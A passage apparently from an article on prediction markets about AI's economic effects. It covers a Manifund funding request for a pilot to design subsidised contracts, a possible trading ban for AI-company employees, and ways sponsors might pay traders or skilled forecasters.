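The economists Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the survey of experts on AI's economic effects, and Andrey Fradkin want to find out what it would take to fund such markets properly. On Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, they asked for $250,000 for a four-month pilot to design contracts, talk to platforms and lawyers, and estimate the subsidy needed. They had raised nothing when they posted the request. The full project would cost around $10 million.

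Their plan would give every contract a fallback source and cancellation rules, as the draft above does. It would also add independent review of settlements and perhaps ban employees of leading AI companies from trading. A ban would be sensible for a question about customer service, since those employees could know about new products before anyone else, but it would also exclude some of the best-informed traders.

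A sponsor could take the other side of bets, which risks its own money, or pay traders to keep their offers to buy and sell close in price. Either would make trading easier but wouldn't guarantee a good forecast. Fradkin and Karger say their project could fail if traders can't build better models than other forecasters.

A sponsor could also pay good forecasters directly, as *How AI will save prediction markets* suggests. It cites research finding that about 3% of Polymarket accounts were skilled winners and took more than 30% of the gains. Metaculus already works roughly this way, and its forecasters don't have to tie up their own money until 2033.
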